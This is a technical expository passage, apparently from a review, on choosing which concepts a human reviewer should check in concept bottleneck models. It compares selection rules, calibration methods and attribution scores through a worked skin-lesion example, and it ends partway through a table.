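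In the paper's experiments, CooP still did better than a simpler policy on birds, chest x-rays and knee x-rays. The simpler policy checked concepts in the same order for every image, and that order was chosen for its average benefit on held-out data. The size of CooP's advantage is unclear, because the abstract reports gains of 5–10% over competitive baselines after five checks, while the results section reports 20–25% over any fixed order.

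In an ablation that removed one part of the score at a time, entropy alone and influence alone each beat the fixed order on birds, and combining them beat both. The paper shows these results only in a graph, so it is hard to say how much better the combination was than entropy alone.

One of the paper's examples also raises doubts about rules that favour uncertain concepts. For a photograph of a bird with closed wings, the fixed order selects bill shape and wing colour, which are fairly easy to see. CooP selects wing shape, which the closed wings hide, and the colour under the tail, which is in shadow. The simulated reviewer can answer because the dataset's labels describe the species as a whole, but a person looking at the photograph might not be able to.

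### Ranking by the chance of changing the decision

A probability that moves from 0.91 to 0.96 changes nothing if the system reports "melanoma" either way. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore rank concepts by how responsive the label is to changes in their values, because this targets the concepts most likely to change the prediction. The label is either 0 or 1, so its expected absolute change is simply the probability that a check will flip it:

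q · [label at a ≠ current label] + (1 − q) · [label at b ≠ current label]

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false.

If the model predicts melanoma whenever its output is above 0.5, only a finding of no irregular vessels can change the lesion's label, by lowering the output to 0.489. The vessels therefore score 0.03, and the other two concepts score 0. If the model instead abstains between 0.05 and 0.95, only the dots can end the abstention, so they are the concept to check. The right choice depends on the decision the output is used for, which gain, entropy and KL divergence don't take into account.

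However, the score is all or nothing. If the output without vessels had been 0.501 instead of 0.489, all three concepts would have scored zero and the rule could not have ranked them. A practical system could use this score first and break ties by gain.

### Learning the order during training

All these rules use a predefined formula. Espinosa Zarlenga, Weller and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Receive Help*, instead train IntCEM, a version of the concept embedding model that learns to choose which concept to check next.

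The training data contain the true concepts and the true class, so the researchers can use an oracle to find the most helpful check for each example. The oracle, called Skyline and taken from the CooP paper, picks the concept whose true value would most increase the probability of the correct class. Skyline can't be used in practice because it requires the correct class. But during training, a small network receives the current concept representations and a list of the concepts already checked, and learns to predict Skyline's choice.

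The researchers train the rest of the model at the same time. In each training step, they reveal some concepts at random, let the network choose up to six more, and penalise wrong predictions before and after these checks. They weight mistakes after the checks more heavily, by a factor of 1.1 for each check, to train the model to use corrections well.

The target of the learned ranking can be calculated for the lesion, although no formula gives the ranking itself. If the detectors and the front-end model are both correctly calibrated, Skyline would choose the dots 73% of the time, pigmentation 15% and the vessels 13% (rounded). A network that imitated Skyline perfectly would assign these probabilities and rank the dots first.

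In tests, the learned policy did at least as well as CooP and was up to twice as fast. A similar policy trained only after the model was finished did worse. However, much of the benefit came from the model rather than the order of the checks. After many checks, IntCEM with randomly chosen concepts was more accurate than an ordinary concept embedding model with concepts chosen by Skyline.

The method requires training the whole model from scratch, which is slow, and researchers have to tune how heavily to weight the policy against concept accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also found more leakage in IntCEM than in the ordinary models. The model responds strongly to wrong corrections too, including deliberately harmful ones.

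They also make the fair criticism of CooP and the KL rule that a large expected change in the output may not be towards the correct class. A learned policy can learn patterns in the detectors' mistakes from its training data, while a formula uses the model's probabilities without correcting them.

### The rules side by side

The table shows the lesion's scores under each rule. "Averaged" means the output comes from full uncertainty propagation, and "direct" means the front-end model receives the probabilities themselves.

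| Rule | Pigmentation | Dots | Irregular vessels | Checked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.0012 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 | dots |
| Concept entropy | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.19 | pigmentation |
| Expected KL change, averaged | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.026 | dots |
| Expected KL change, direct | 0.010 | 0.056 | 0.037 | dots |
| Expected entropy fall, averaged | 0.011 | 0.046 | 0.026 | dots |
| Expected entropy fall, direct | −0.014 | −0.043 | −0.002 | vessels |
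| CooP's influence term, averaged | 0 | 0 | 0 | no ranking |
| CooP's influence term, direct | 0.006 | 0.024 | 0.010 | dots |
| Probability of flipping the label at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 | vessels |
| Perfect imitation of Skyline | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.13 | dots |

No rule is best on every dataset. Shin and colleagues found that entropy did very well on a bird dataset, while the KL rule did best on SkinCon, a set of skin images. The KL rule beat random choice only modestly on SkinCon, partly because correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%, compared with zero on the bird dataset.

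Entropy lost its advantage on synthetic data with very noisy inputs, where the detectors were so poor that their uncertainty was a poor guide to where they were wrong. For comparison, Shin and colleagues also ranked concepts by the detectors' actual errors, which nobody would know in practice. This ranking did exceptionally well in their main tests, and its lead over the usable rules widened as the data got noisier.

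A team choosing a rule should test several on its own data. Entropy is a sensible baseline because it takes almost no extra computation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tried several policies on their own models and found that entropy and CooP gave consistently better results than random choice or a fixed order. A more elaborate rule should beat entropy before anyone relies on it.

### Costs, groups and shared budgets

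For chest x-rays, the CooP researchers consulted experts and rated the effort of checking each concept as 1 if it was very easy to label, 3 if moderately difficult and 10 if very difficult. Including these ratings in the score gave better accuracy for the same total effort than ignoring them.

CooP subtracts the cost from the score, but a rule could also divide the score by the cost. Subtraction requires choosing a weight, γ, that sets how much uncertainty or influence is worth one unit of cost. Division avoids that choice but can favour trivial concepts with very low costs. Ignoring cost can also make a rule look better than it is. On bird data, Shin and colleagues noticed that the KL rule tended to pick concepts that took annotators longer to label, although it still beat random choice once they counted labelling time.

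When several concepts are alternative answers to one question, Shin and colleagues score them as a group by averaging their individual scores, but they suspect that this loses information. For example, suppose a bird's wing is equally likely to be black or brown, and the detectors rule out eight other colours. The ten concepts have an average entropy of 0.2 bits. A separate yes-or-no concept with a probability of 0.9 has an entropy of 0.47 bits and would be checked first, although the wing colour is more uncertain.

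It is better to treat the group as one question with several possible answers. Its entropy is then 1 bit, as it should be. Gain extends in the same way, as the variance of the output over all the possible answers:

Gain(group) = Σ_v q_v · (f_v − p)²

Here q_v is the probability of answer v, and f_v is the output if the reviewer gives that answer.

Shin and colleagues also compared a fixed number of corrections per photograph with a budget shared across the whole batch. The shared budget did at least as well under every rule they tried, and better under most. Sharing a budget requires having the cases available together, so a clinic that has to answer each patient on arrival can't save its checks for a harder case that may come later.

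### Concepts that matter only in combination

All these rules choose one concept at a time, which can fail badly when two concepts are useful only together. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a form is valid only if the applicant ticked exactly one of two boxes, but the scan is so poor that the detectors give each box a 0.5 probability of being ticked.

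The form has a 50% chance of being valid. If a reviewer checks only the first box, the chance stays at 50% whether or not the box is ticked, because validity then depends entirely on the second. The same is true if she checks only the second box. Each box therefore has zero gain, zero expected KL change, zero expected fall in entropy and zero chance of flipping the label, even though checking both boxes determines whether the form is valid.

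Now add a third concept that has a slight effect, so that the output is

f(c) = 0.1 + 0.7 · (c₁ XOR c₂) + 0.1 · c₃

and let all three have a probability of 0.5. The third concept has a gain of 0.0025 and the other two have none. With a budget of two checks, ranking by gain spends the first on the third concept and the second on one of the boxes, which leaves the output at 0.45 or 0.55. Checking the two boxes instead would move it to 0.15 or 0.85.

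Entropy works somewhat better because it doesn't use the front-end model. Both boxes get the highest possible score, so they would rank above a third concept with a probability of, say, 0.6. CooP also benefits from this through its uncertainty term.

In a logistic regression, each concept either always raises the output or always lowers it, so the model can't represent XOR, and any uncertain concept with a non-zero weight has some gain. The problem arises with front-end models that can combine concepts, such as the small neural network that the CooP researchers used for chest x-rays.

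But a milder version affects the logistic model whenever the score depends on a threshold. Suppose the detectors give the lesion's dots 0.6 and its vessels 0.9, with pigmentation still at 0.5. The output is 0.857, and no single check can raise it above 0.95, so every concept has zero chance of ending the abstention. Checking both dots and vessels has a 54% chance of finding both, which would raise the output to 0.967 and end the abstention.

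Scoring pairs of concepts would solve both examples. 112 concepts form 6,216 pairs, which is manageable, but 227,920 sets of three, and the number keeps growing quickly with set size. Even Skyline, which has access to all the answers, picks one concept at a time because searching every possible order would take too long. A reasonable compromise is to score pairs only when all the single scores are close to zero.

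### Letting one answer update the other concepts

Confirming one concept normally doesn't change the predictions for the others, so a reviewer who confirms that a bird has a white wing may also have to confirm its white belly. This wastes a check because the two often occur together.

Singhi, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a small network that runs after every check. It takes the current concept values, including the confirmed ones, and predicts new values for the unchecked concepts, without overwriting what the reviewer entered. The researchers train it by simulating sequences of checks on the training data and penalising the difference between its predictions and the true concepts, so it needs no additional labels. The network can be added to a finished model without changing that model.

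The updated probabilities also determine which concept the reviewer checks next. After the reviewer confirms the white wing, the prediction about the belly becomes less uncertain and moves down the list. On CUB, the baseline model needed 13 corrections per photograph to raise its accuracy from about 68% to 90%. Across the three datasets, realignment reduced the corrections needed to reach a given level of performance by more than 70% in the best cases.

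A stochastic concept bottleneck model (SCBM) makes the relationships explicit. It works with each concept's logit, log(q/(1 − q)), which is 0 at a probability of 0.5 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. The model predicts an average logit μ for every concept, together with a covariance matrix Σ that records which logits tend to be high or low together. When the reviewer confirms one concept and its logit changes to η, the average logit of a related concept changes to

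μ_new = μ_related + (covariance of the two / variance of the confirmed one) · (η − μ_confirmed)

Suppose white wing and white belly both start at a probability of 0.5, so their average logits are 0. Each logit has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8. If confirming white wing sets its probability to 0.95, its logit rises to 2.94. The logit for white belly then rises to 0.8 × 2.94 = 2.36, a probability of 0.91.

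The value entered for "confirmed" makes a large difference. It can't be 1, because the logit of 1 is infinite. Entering 0.999 instead of 0.95 would raise the belly's value to 0.996, even though the reviewer has reported the same thing. Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of choosing this value in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* and found that none was consistently best.

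Their main contribution is a way to add the covariance matrix to an existing model. They freeze everything else and train only the new part, optionally with simulated checks. The table shows their results on CUB. The last two columns give the average accuracy, between 0 and 1, as the number of checked concepts goes from none to all 112.

| Model | Training time | Accuracy, no checks | Average with random checks | Average with checks ranked by uncertainty |
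|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7,204 s | 67.4% | 0.893 | 0.955 |
| SCBM, trained from scratch | 8,134 s | 65.5% | 0.909 | 0.967 |
| Post-hoc SCBM | 740 s (added to a standard model) | 68.4% | 0.908 | 0.968 |
| Post-hoc SCBM, trained with simulated checks | 14,084 s (added to a standard model) | 68.2% | 0.885 | 0.970 |

Choosing the concepts well mattered more than modelling their relationships. Switching the standard model from random order to uncertainty raised the average by 0.062, and adding the covariance matrix to a model that already used uncertainty raised it by another 0.013. The averages don't show what happens in the first few checks, which are the ones a busy reviewer will make. In those checks, the model trained from scratch improved faster than the ordinary post-hoc version. The version trained with simulated checks overtook the model trained from scratch only after about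 20 checks. Hoffmann and colleagues tested only one dataset.

Relationships between concepts can also change which one should be checked first. Suppose that every lesion without irregular vessels also has no dots, while the detectors' probabilities for the second lesion stay the same. Finding no vessels would then also rule out dots, and the output would fall to 0.194 instead of 0.489. The gain for vessels rises from 0.0054 to 0.0154 and the gain for dots rises from 0.0060 to 0.0104, so the vessels should now be checked first.

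## How miscalibrated probabilities change the ranking

Most rules for choosing concepts treat the detectors' probabilities as accurate. When a detector gives irregular vessels a probability of 0.97, gain is calculated as if a reviewer would find them in 97 of 100 such lesions. If she would find them in only 90, the model can flag the wrong concept or diagnose a lesion that it should have passed to her.

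### Measuring calibration

A reliability diagram is the usual way to look for such errors. It groups held-out cases into bins by predicted probability, then plots the share of positive cases in each bin against the bin's average prediction. The points of a calibrated detector lie on the diagonal. A point at 0.97 across and 0.90 up means the detector overstates the concept's probability in that bin by an average of seven percentage points.

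Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |observed share in bin b − average prediction in bin b|

A low ECE can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the vessel detector scores 800 lesions at 0.10, of which 80 have irregular vessels, and 200 at 0.97, of which 180 have them. The ECE is only 0.2 × 0.07 = 0.014, because the detector is perfectly calibrated on the 800 lesions it scores at 0.10.

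ECE also changes with the choice of bins, so Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026) prefer a cumulative measure, ECCE, in *Concepts Worth Having*. ECCE sorts the cases by score, keeps a running total of outcome minus prediction, divides it by the number of cases, and takes the difference between its highest and lowest values.

Neither number shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) tested a language-model encoder that answers fixed questions about documents such as invoices and security alerts. Its ECE was 0.214. The model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 0.553 and an accuracy of 0.767, although its documentation read like a warning about overconfidence. Underconfident models send reviewers unnecessary cases, and overconfident models leave out cases that need review.

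### One wrong probability, traced through the lesion

The second lesion had predictions of 0.5 for pigmentation, 0.7 for dots and 0.97 for vessels. Suppose that vessels are present in only 90% of the lesions scored 0.97, and that everything else is correct.

| | Vessels taken as 0.97 | Vessels at the true 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, pigmentation | 0.0012 | 0.0016 |
| Gain, dots | 0.0060 | 0.0074 |
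| Gain, irregular vessels | 0.0054 | 0.0166 |
| Output before any check | 0.906 | 0.876 |
| Output if the reviewer finds dots | 0.957 | 0.932 |

The error affects the ranking mainly through the factor q(1 − q), which is 0.029 at the detector's probability of 0.97 and 0.090 at the true probability of 0.90. The true gain for vessels is three times the calculated one, so vessels should rank first instead of dots. A seven-point error between 0.57 and 0.50 would change the factor by only 2%. Gain is most sensitive to miscalibration where the detector is nearly certain, and in this example an overstatement of half a percentage point would reverse the top two concepts.

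The order does not change when the concepts are ranked by entropy, because vessels are still the most certain of the three. The expected absolute change in the output, the score used in the Sudoku test, contains the same q(1 − q) factor, but dots stay narrowly ahead, at 0.079 against 0.077, because the gap under that rule was wider to begin with.

The wrong probability also raises the averaged output, which slightly raises the gains of the other two concepts. The higher output matters more because it can stop the model from abstaining. If the clinic requires 90% confidence (τ = 0.10), the overconfident model diagnoses melanoma at 0.906 and no reviewer sees the lesion. A calibrated model would have put the output at 0.876 and abstained. Checking the vessels would then have raised the output to 0.919 in 90% of such lesions, enough for a diagnosis. In the other 10%, which the overconfident model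 also diagnoses as melanoma, the check would have lowered the output to 0.489, or about even odds.

At the stricter 95% requirement, the model abstains either way and flags the dots. If the reviewer correctly reports that they are present, the model calculates a probability of 0.957 and makes the diagnosis. The true probability is 0.932, so the model should still have abstained.

### The accuracy guarantee, and what it depends on

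If the output is calibrated, selective accuracy can't fall below 1 − τ. The proof uses Joren and colleagues' definition of calibration, which requires that, for every value of t, a share t of all the cases given an output of t are positive.

The model predicts "melanoma" only when its output is above 1 − τ. Because the model is calibrated, a share t of the cases with output t are melanomas, so more than 1 − τ of these predictions are correct. It predicts "no melanoma" only when its output is below τ. Of those predictions with output t, a share 1 − t are correct, which is also more than 1 − τ. Selective accuracy is an average of these shares, so it can't be lower than 1 − τ.

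Without calibration, accuracy can fall short of the promised level by the amount of overconfidence. If the stated confidence on the answered cases exceeds the true accuracy by 3 points on average, a promised 90% may turn out to be 87%. Even when an output is calibrated overall, it may not be calibrated for a particular group. For example, an output of 0.95 can be calibrated overall while 99% of such cases are positive at one hospital and 91% at another of the same size.

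The fallback, choosing τ on held-out data, works only if nothing else was fitted to those data. Nandakishore picked the lowest confidence threshold that kept errors to at most 10% on 1,000 decisions. The error rate was 9.2% on those decisions but 14.0% on 1,000 new ones. He had fitted both the recalibration and the threshold to the same decisions, so the 9.2% was an underestimate. If he had chosen the threshold by the upper end of a 95% confidence bound, the error rate on new decisions would have been 10.1%, but the model would have answered 53% of them instead of 67%.

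### Calibrated detectors can still give a miscalibrated output

The proof needs a calibrated final output. Calibrating the detectors and the front-end model separately doesn't ensure that.

Suppose two concepts always occur together, each is present in half the cases, and the output is positive only if both are present (an AND rule). Both detectors output 0.5 for every case, which is perfectly calibrated, and the front-end model is always right when given the true concept values. Uncertainty propagation multiplies the two probabilities and gives a 0.25 probability of a positive output, but the output is positive in half the cases.

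The ranking is also affected, because the model underestimates the gain from the first check. It calculates that finding the first concept raises the output to 0.5 and not finding it lowers the output to 0, a gain of 0.0625. The true gain is 0.25, because the first check settles the case. After a positive result, the model would still abstain and prompt a second check whose result is already known.

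With an OR rule, where either concept is enough, the error is dangerous because it makes the model overconfident. If both detectors correctly report 0.8, propagation gives 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96, so the model answers even when 95% confidence is required, but it is right only 80% of the time.

Recalibrating the final output on held-out cases restores the guarantee for cases nobody has reviewed. It doesn't correct the gains, and the guarantee may not hold after a check, because an output of 0.5 after a confirmation can correspond to a different actual frequency than 0.5 on an unreviewed case. A team would also have to simulate checks on the held-out cases and recalibrate those outputs. Stochastic concept bottleneck models address the cause by modelling the dependence between concepts directly.

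### Three ways to recalibrate

Recalibration leaves the detector as it is and fits a curve from its scores to observed frequencies, using cases with known concept labels.

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, q′ = σ(A·z + B), where z is the detector's raw score, usually its logit. The parameter A stretches or compresses the scores, and B shifts them all up or down.

Temperature scaling drops the shift and divides every logit by a single number, T. A T above 1 moves probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 moves them towards 0 or 1. A T of 1.58 turns 0.97 into 0.90. If all the detectors share that temperature, the probability of dots falls from 0.70 to 0.63 and that of pigmentation stays at 0.50. A shared temperature never changes a ranking by entropy, because it keeps the concepts in the same order of distance from 0.5. It can change a ranking by gain, and here it puts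 vessels first, with a gain of 0.018 against 0.008 for dots.

Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower probability. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), which calibrates models that score reasoning steps, describes the usual algorithm, pool adjacent violators. Suppose three equally large groups of cases have scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, and the concept is present in 55%, 75% and 65% of cases, respectively. The last two percentages are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges those groups and gives both a probability of 0.70. The result is a step function that can approximate any rising curve.

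Isotonic regression's flexibility requires data. In *When to Act* (2026), a study of software that predicts a person's intentions so that a robot can assist, isotonic regression reached an ECE of 0.039, against 0.071 for temperature scaling and 0.085 for Platt scaling, though the isotonic method adjusted only the confidence in the top prediction. By contrast, Nandakishore found that isotonic regression had the lowest log loss (a penalty for confident mistakes) on the data used to fit it, but a loss of 0.774 on new data, worse than the original model's 0.703. Scaling with a single temperature lowered the loss on new data to 0.536 and the ECE from 0.204 to 0.037.

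Isotonic regression can also output a probability of exactly 1, if every case used to fit its top step was positive. Then q(1 − q) is zero, so the concept has no gain whatever its weight, and no reviewer will be asked to check it. In Nandakishore's test, the most confident error on a security incident had a recalibrated confidence of 1.0.

*When Lower Harm Misleads* (2026) tests methods that rescale how far a correction moves the output without changing the concept probabilities, so a miscalibrated q stays miscalibrated.

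### Pooling the concepts before recalibrating

The CooP policy needs accurate uncertainties, so *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* applies isotonic regression to the concept probabilities. It fits one curve to the pooled concepts, which can hide opposite errors in different detectors.

Suppose the detectors for dots and vessels each assign a probability of 0.8 to 100 lesions. Dots are present in 95 of the dot detector's lesions, and vessels are present in 65 of the vessel detector's. Pooled, 160 of 200 predictions are correct, or 80%, so the curve leaves 0.8 unchanged and the pooled ECE is zero. Suppose also that finding dots moves the output by 0.4 and finding vessels moves it by 0.3, regardless of whether the other concept is present.

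| Concept | Pooled q | Gain | Separate q | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 0.80 | 0.026 | 0.95 | 0.008 |
| Irregular vessels | 0.80 | 0.014 | 0.65 | 0.020 |

Recalibrating each concept separately reverses the order. It would also change a ranking by entropy, in which the two concepts tie at 0.8. A single rising curve for all concepts can't break that tie, because it always gives two concepts with the same score the same new probability.

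*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (2025) measures calibration for each concept on a driving dataset and then averages the results, which at least exposes the problem. Fixing it requires enough labelled examples of every concept, and many of the 112 bird concepts are rare, so fitting a single temperature per concept is probably safer than fitting 112 isotonic curves. Separate temperatures may be unnecessary if the detectors err in similar ways. Nandakishore fitted separate temperatures to three types of question, got values between 0.41 and 0.54, and improved the log loss by only 0.001 over one shared temperature.

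CooP also fits its curve on the data the detectors were trained on, where they are likely to look more accurate than they are. Nandakishore measured the effect of this mistake in a retrained version of his model. The ECE on the test set was 0.024 when the temperatures were fitted to unseen cases and 0.087 when they were fitted to training cases.

### Calibrated and useless

A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still not help in choosing what to check. If 30% of lesions have dots, a detector that reports 0.3 for every lesion is calibrated, and its uncertainty factor is 0.21 on every photograph, blurred or sharp. If every detector reports the same probability for all lesions, gain produces the same ranking for each lesion and gives no basis for prioritizing one patient over another when a batch shares a budget.

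A better detector might report 0.9 for a quarter of the lesions and 0.1 for the rest. It is also calibrated and has the same 30% average, but it separates lesions that probably have dots from lesions that probably don't. ECE is zero for both detectors, but the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is 0.21 for the first and 0.09 for the second. Anyone comparing detectors for concept review should report a score like this alongside the calibration error.

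### How well calibrated concept scores are

Concept papers usually report accuracy, but Debole and colleagues measured calibration on four image datasets. They tested a standard concept bottleneck model with full concept labels and three models that get their concepts from vision-language models, which relate images to text. LaBo uses the similarity between an image and a concept's description as the score. LF-CBM trains detectors to imitate such similarities, and VLG-CBM trains them on labels from an object-detection model. Their own model, VH-CBM, uses a Gaussian process to predict each concept from an image's position in a vision-language model's internal space. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that infers labels from similar labelled examples. VH-CBM had expert labels for only 340 images. The linear probe, a simple classifier, used the same kind of input as VH-CBM. The table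 gives the calibration error (ECCE), where 0 is perfect.

| Model | Shapes3d (rendered objects) | CelebA (faces) | Derma (skin lesions) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, all labels | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| LaBo | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| LF-CBM | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Linear probe | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| VH-CBM | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

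LaBo's similarity scores were never meant to be probabilities, so using them unconverted in the gain formula would be meaningless. More surprisingly, the standard model identified concepts almost perfectly on Shapes3d, with an F1 score of 0.99, yet had a calibration error of 0.38. Both can be true only if its scores were on average at least 0.38 away from the correct 0 or 1. Debole and colleagues gave rare concepts extra weight in training, which distorts probabilities, but that hardly explains such a large error in a detector that is nearly always right. The way they computed the scores may be partly responsible, so the figure shouldn't be taken as typical of concept bottleneck models. Still, it shows that an accurate detector can have poorly calibrated scores. A score 0.38 from the truth has an uncertainty factor of 0.24, almost the maximum, so gain would treat the concept as uncertain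 even though the detector has it right.

A model that is well calibrated on familiar data may become miscalibrated when the inputs change. Nandakishore wrote 120 claims about 24 invented documents from the same four fields of work and asked the model whether each claim was supported. Accuracy was 61.7%, against 85.8% on the yes-or-no questions in the original test, and no confidence threshold brought the error rate down to 10% on the cases the model answered. In a separate test, he deleted the message thread from customer-service cases. Accuracy fell from 80% to 33%, but average confidence fell by only 11 points, which would give a reviewer far too little warning. These are small tests of one model by one researcher, and another language model produced the labels in the original benchmark. The tests also covered only answers to fixed questions, and no front-end model computed a decision from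 those answers.

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether calibration improves the choice of concepts, by running one selection rule on one model with both raw and recalibrated probabilities. CooP's ablation removed entropy or influence from the score but never the recalibration. The nearest evidence is Nandakishore's finding that recalibration raised the share of decisions above a fixed confidence threshold of 0.70 from 18.8% to 67.2%. A single temperature only slightly improved the ranking of decisions by their likelihood of error, from 0.766 to 0.780 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Calibration therefore mattered much more for deciding when to answer than for ordering cases by confidence. However, he didn't test its effect on gain, which multiplies uncertainty by influence.

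Debole and colleagues used well-calibrated uncertainties to choose which concepts to label in training images, not which to check in new cases. In their tables, choosing the most uncertain concepts gave F1 scores 1 to 3 points higher than random choice on all four datasets with one image encoder. With the other encoder, the scores were 2 to 4 points lower than random choice on three datasets and no different on the fourth.

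### Other ways to express uncertainty

A single probability doesn't show whether a photograph is hard to read or the detector has seen few similar ones. Probabilistic concept models try to capture more by predicting a spread for each concept, but this doesn't necessarily make their uncertainty estimates more accurate. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* compared the spread from ProbCBM with the plain q(1 − q) of another model on randomly chosen photographs. ProbCBM often gave low uncertainty to concepts that were visibly unclear. The paper treats these examples as limited evidence.

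Conformal prediction replaces the probability with a set of possible answers. It uses held-out cases to choose a cut-off so that the set contains the true answer at least a chosen share of the time, such as 90%. This works even if the underlying scores are miscalibrated, provided the new cases come from the same source as the held-out ones. For a yes-or-no concept, a set containing both answers is useful because it marks the concept as unresolved, but it doesn't rank the unresolved concepts for review.

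Badly miscalibrated scores make conformal sets grow until they contain almost everything. In *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026), a baseline method on a two-digit task returned all 100 possible pairs of digits. The paper's method, which removes combinations inconsistent with the possible labels, reduced this to about 12. Across the tests, its sets contained the true concepts 7 to 10 percentage points less often than the baseline's.

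The 90% guarantee may also apply to the class rather than the concepts. In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability*, Zhang, Barry and Brandao (2025) give each class a template of concepts that should be present or absent, and build a conformal set of classes whose templates are close to the predictions. They also break down the distance between predictions and template by concept, and interpret each part as that concept's contribution to the uncertainty. But a required concept with a predicted probability of 0 contributes the maximum of 1, while a concept at 0.5 contributes half as much. A reviewer who followed those numbers would check the confident prediction before the uncertain one.

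## Attribution scores as a ranking of concepts

An attribution score measures how much an input contributed to an output. Researchers developed many of these scores as saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier, but the same formulas work for concepts. Standard software computes them, so it is tempting to use them to choose which concepts a reviewer should check.

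The second lesion has probabilities of 0.5 for pigmentation, 0.7 for dots and 0.97 for irregular vessels. Gain ranks the dots first, but every attribution score below ranks the vessels first.

### From front-end weights to Shapley values

The simplest attribution score is the size of a concept's weight in the front-end model. Weights don't depend on the photograph, so this score ranks the concepts in the same order for every lesion.

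The gradient, ∂f/∂q_k, is the rate at which the output changes as the probability of concept k changes. If a logistic regression takes the probabilities directly as inputs, each gradient is the concept's weight times a factor that all the concepts share, so the gradients rank the concepts in the same order as the weights. With the averaged output, the gradients also depend on how the concepts combine.

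Gradient times input, q_k · ∂f/∂q_k, is the contribution score from the first lesion. It is small for a concept that could have a large effect but is probably absent.

A gradient only describes the output close to the current prediction. Once several concepts have pushed a logistic output close to 1, all the gradients are small, even for the concepts that pushed it there. Integrated gradients, the method proposed in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), averages the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input q′ to the actual input:

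IG_k = (q_k − q′_k) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(q′ + t(q − q′))/∂q_k dt

The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the output at the baseline. For a baseline lesion with none of the three concepts, the output is 0.119, so the scores add up to 0.906 − 0.119 = 0.787.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Here the members are concepts, and v(S) is the output when the concepts in S have their predicted probabilities and the others have their baseline values. A concept's score is the average change in the output when it joins the others, taken over every possible order of joining:

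φ_k = Σ_S [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] · [v(S ∪ {k}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set S that leaves out concept k, and m is the number of concepts. The number of sets doubles with each additional concept, so models with many concepts need approximations. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) warns that approximations may slightly break the properties that make Shapley values attractive.

Shapley values and integrated gradients are identical for the averaged output if they use the same baseline. The averaged output contains only products of different concepts' probabilities, and both methods split the effect of each product equally among its concepts.

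| Score | Pigmentation | Dots | Irregular vessels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Gradient | 0.070 | 0.169 | 0.430 |
| Gradient times input | 0.035 | 0.118 | 0.417 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline 0 | 0.066 | 0.204 | 0.517 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline 0.5 | 0 | 0.046 | 0.214 |
| Gain | 0.0012 | 0.0060 | 0.0054 |

Attribution scores depend heavily on the baseline. With a baseline of 0.5 for every concept, pigmentation gets a score of zero because its predicted probability is also 0.5, even though its prediction is the most uncertain.

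Supporters of integrated gradients point out that it is the only method of its kind that satisfies a list of reasonable axioms. For example, a concept that the function ignores must score zero, and two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that each uniqueness proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance, so the method still rests on assumptions. The axioms also concern how to divide credit for an output, and none accounts for the chance that an input is wrong.

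### The link between gradient and gain

The averaged output is q_k · a + (1 − q_k) · b, where a and b are again the outputs if the reviewer does or doesn't find concept k. Neither depends on q_k, so the output is a straight line in q_k whose gradient is a − b, and the gain formula of Joren and colleagues becomes

Gain(k) = q_k(1 − q_k) · (∂f/∂q_k)²

Attribution scores have no equivalent of the uncertainty factor q_k(1 − q_k). For the lesion, the squared gradient of the vessels is about 6.5 times that of the dots, but the vessels' uncertainty factor is about 7.2 times smaller, so the dots have a slightly higher gain.

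The formula also reduces the computation needed to find gain. When the averaged output is calculated exactly, a single backward pass (the standard procedure for computing gradients) gives the gradient for every concept, and therefore every gain, without trying each possible answer.

This shortcut doesn't work if the front-end model receives the probabilities directly, because the output is then nonlinear in them. The gradient for vessels is 0.161, but entering 1 instead of 0 changes the output by 0.473. Using the gradient in the gain formula would give vessels a gain of 0.0008 instead of 0.0065 and move it from first place to second.

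### The blind spot for concepts predicted absent

Suppose the detector gives the vessels a probability of 0.03 instead of 0.97, so that it is now as certain they are absent as it was that they were present. Their gradient stays at 0.430 because it depends only on the other concepts. Gradient times input falls from 0.417 to 0.013, while gain stays at 0.0054.

The low attribution score is a reasonable account of the output, because vessels that are probably absent contributed almost nothing to it. But the detector is as likely to be wrong at 0.03 as at 0.97, and an error would affect the output just as much. Finding the vessels would raise the output from 0.502 to 0.919.

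Here the vessels should still be checked last, because the gains of pigmentation and dots rise to 0.010 and 0.036. The blind spot is more harmful in a third lesion, where the detectors output 0.5 for pigmentation, 0.95 for dots and 0.2 for vessels.

| Concept | q_k | Output if found present | Output if found absent | Gradient times input | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigmentation | 0.50 | 0.762 | 0.573 | 0.094 | 0.0089 |
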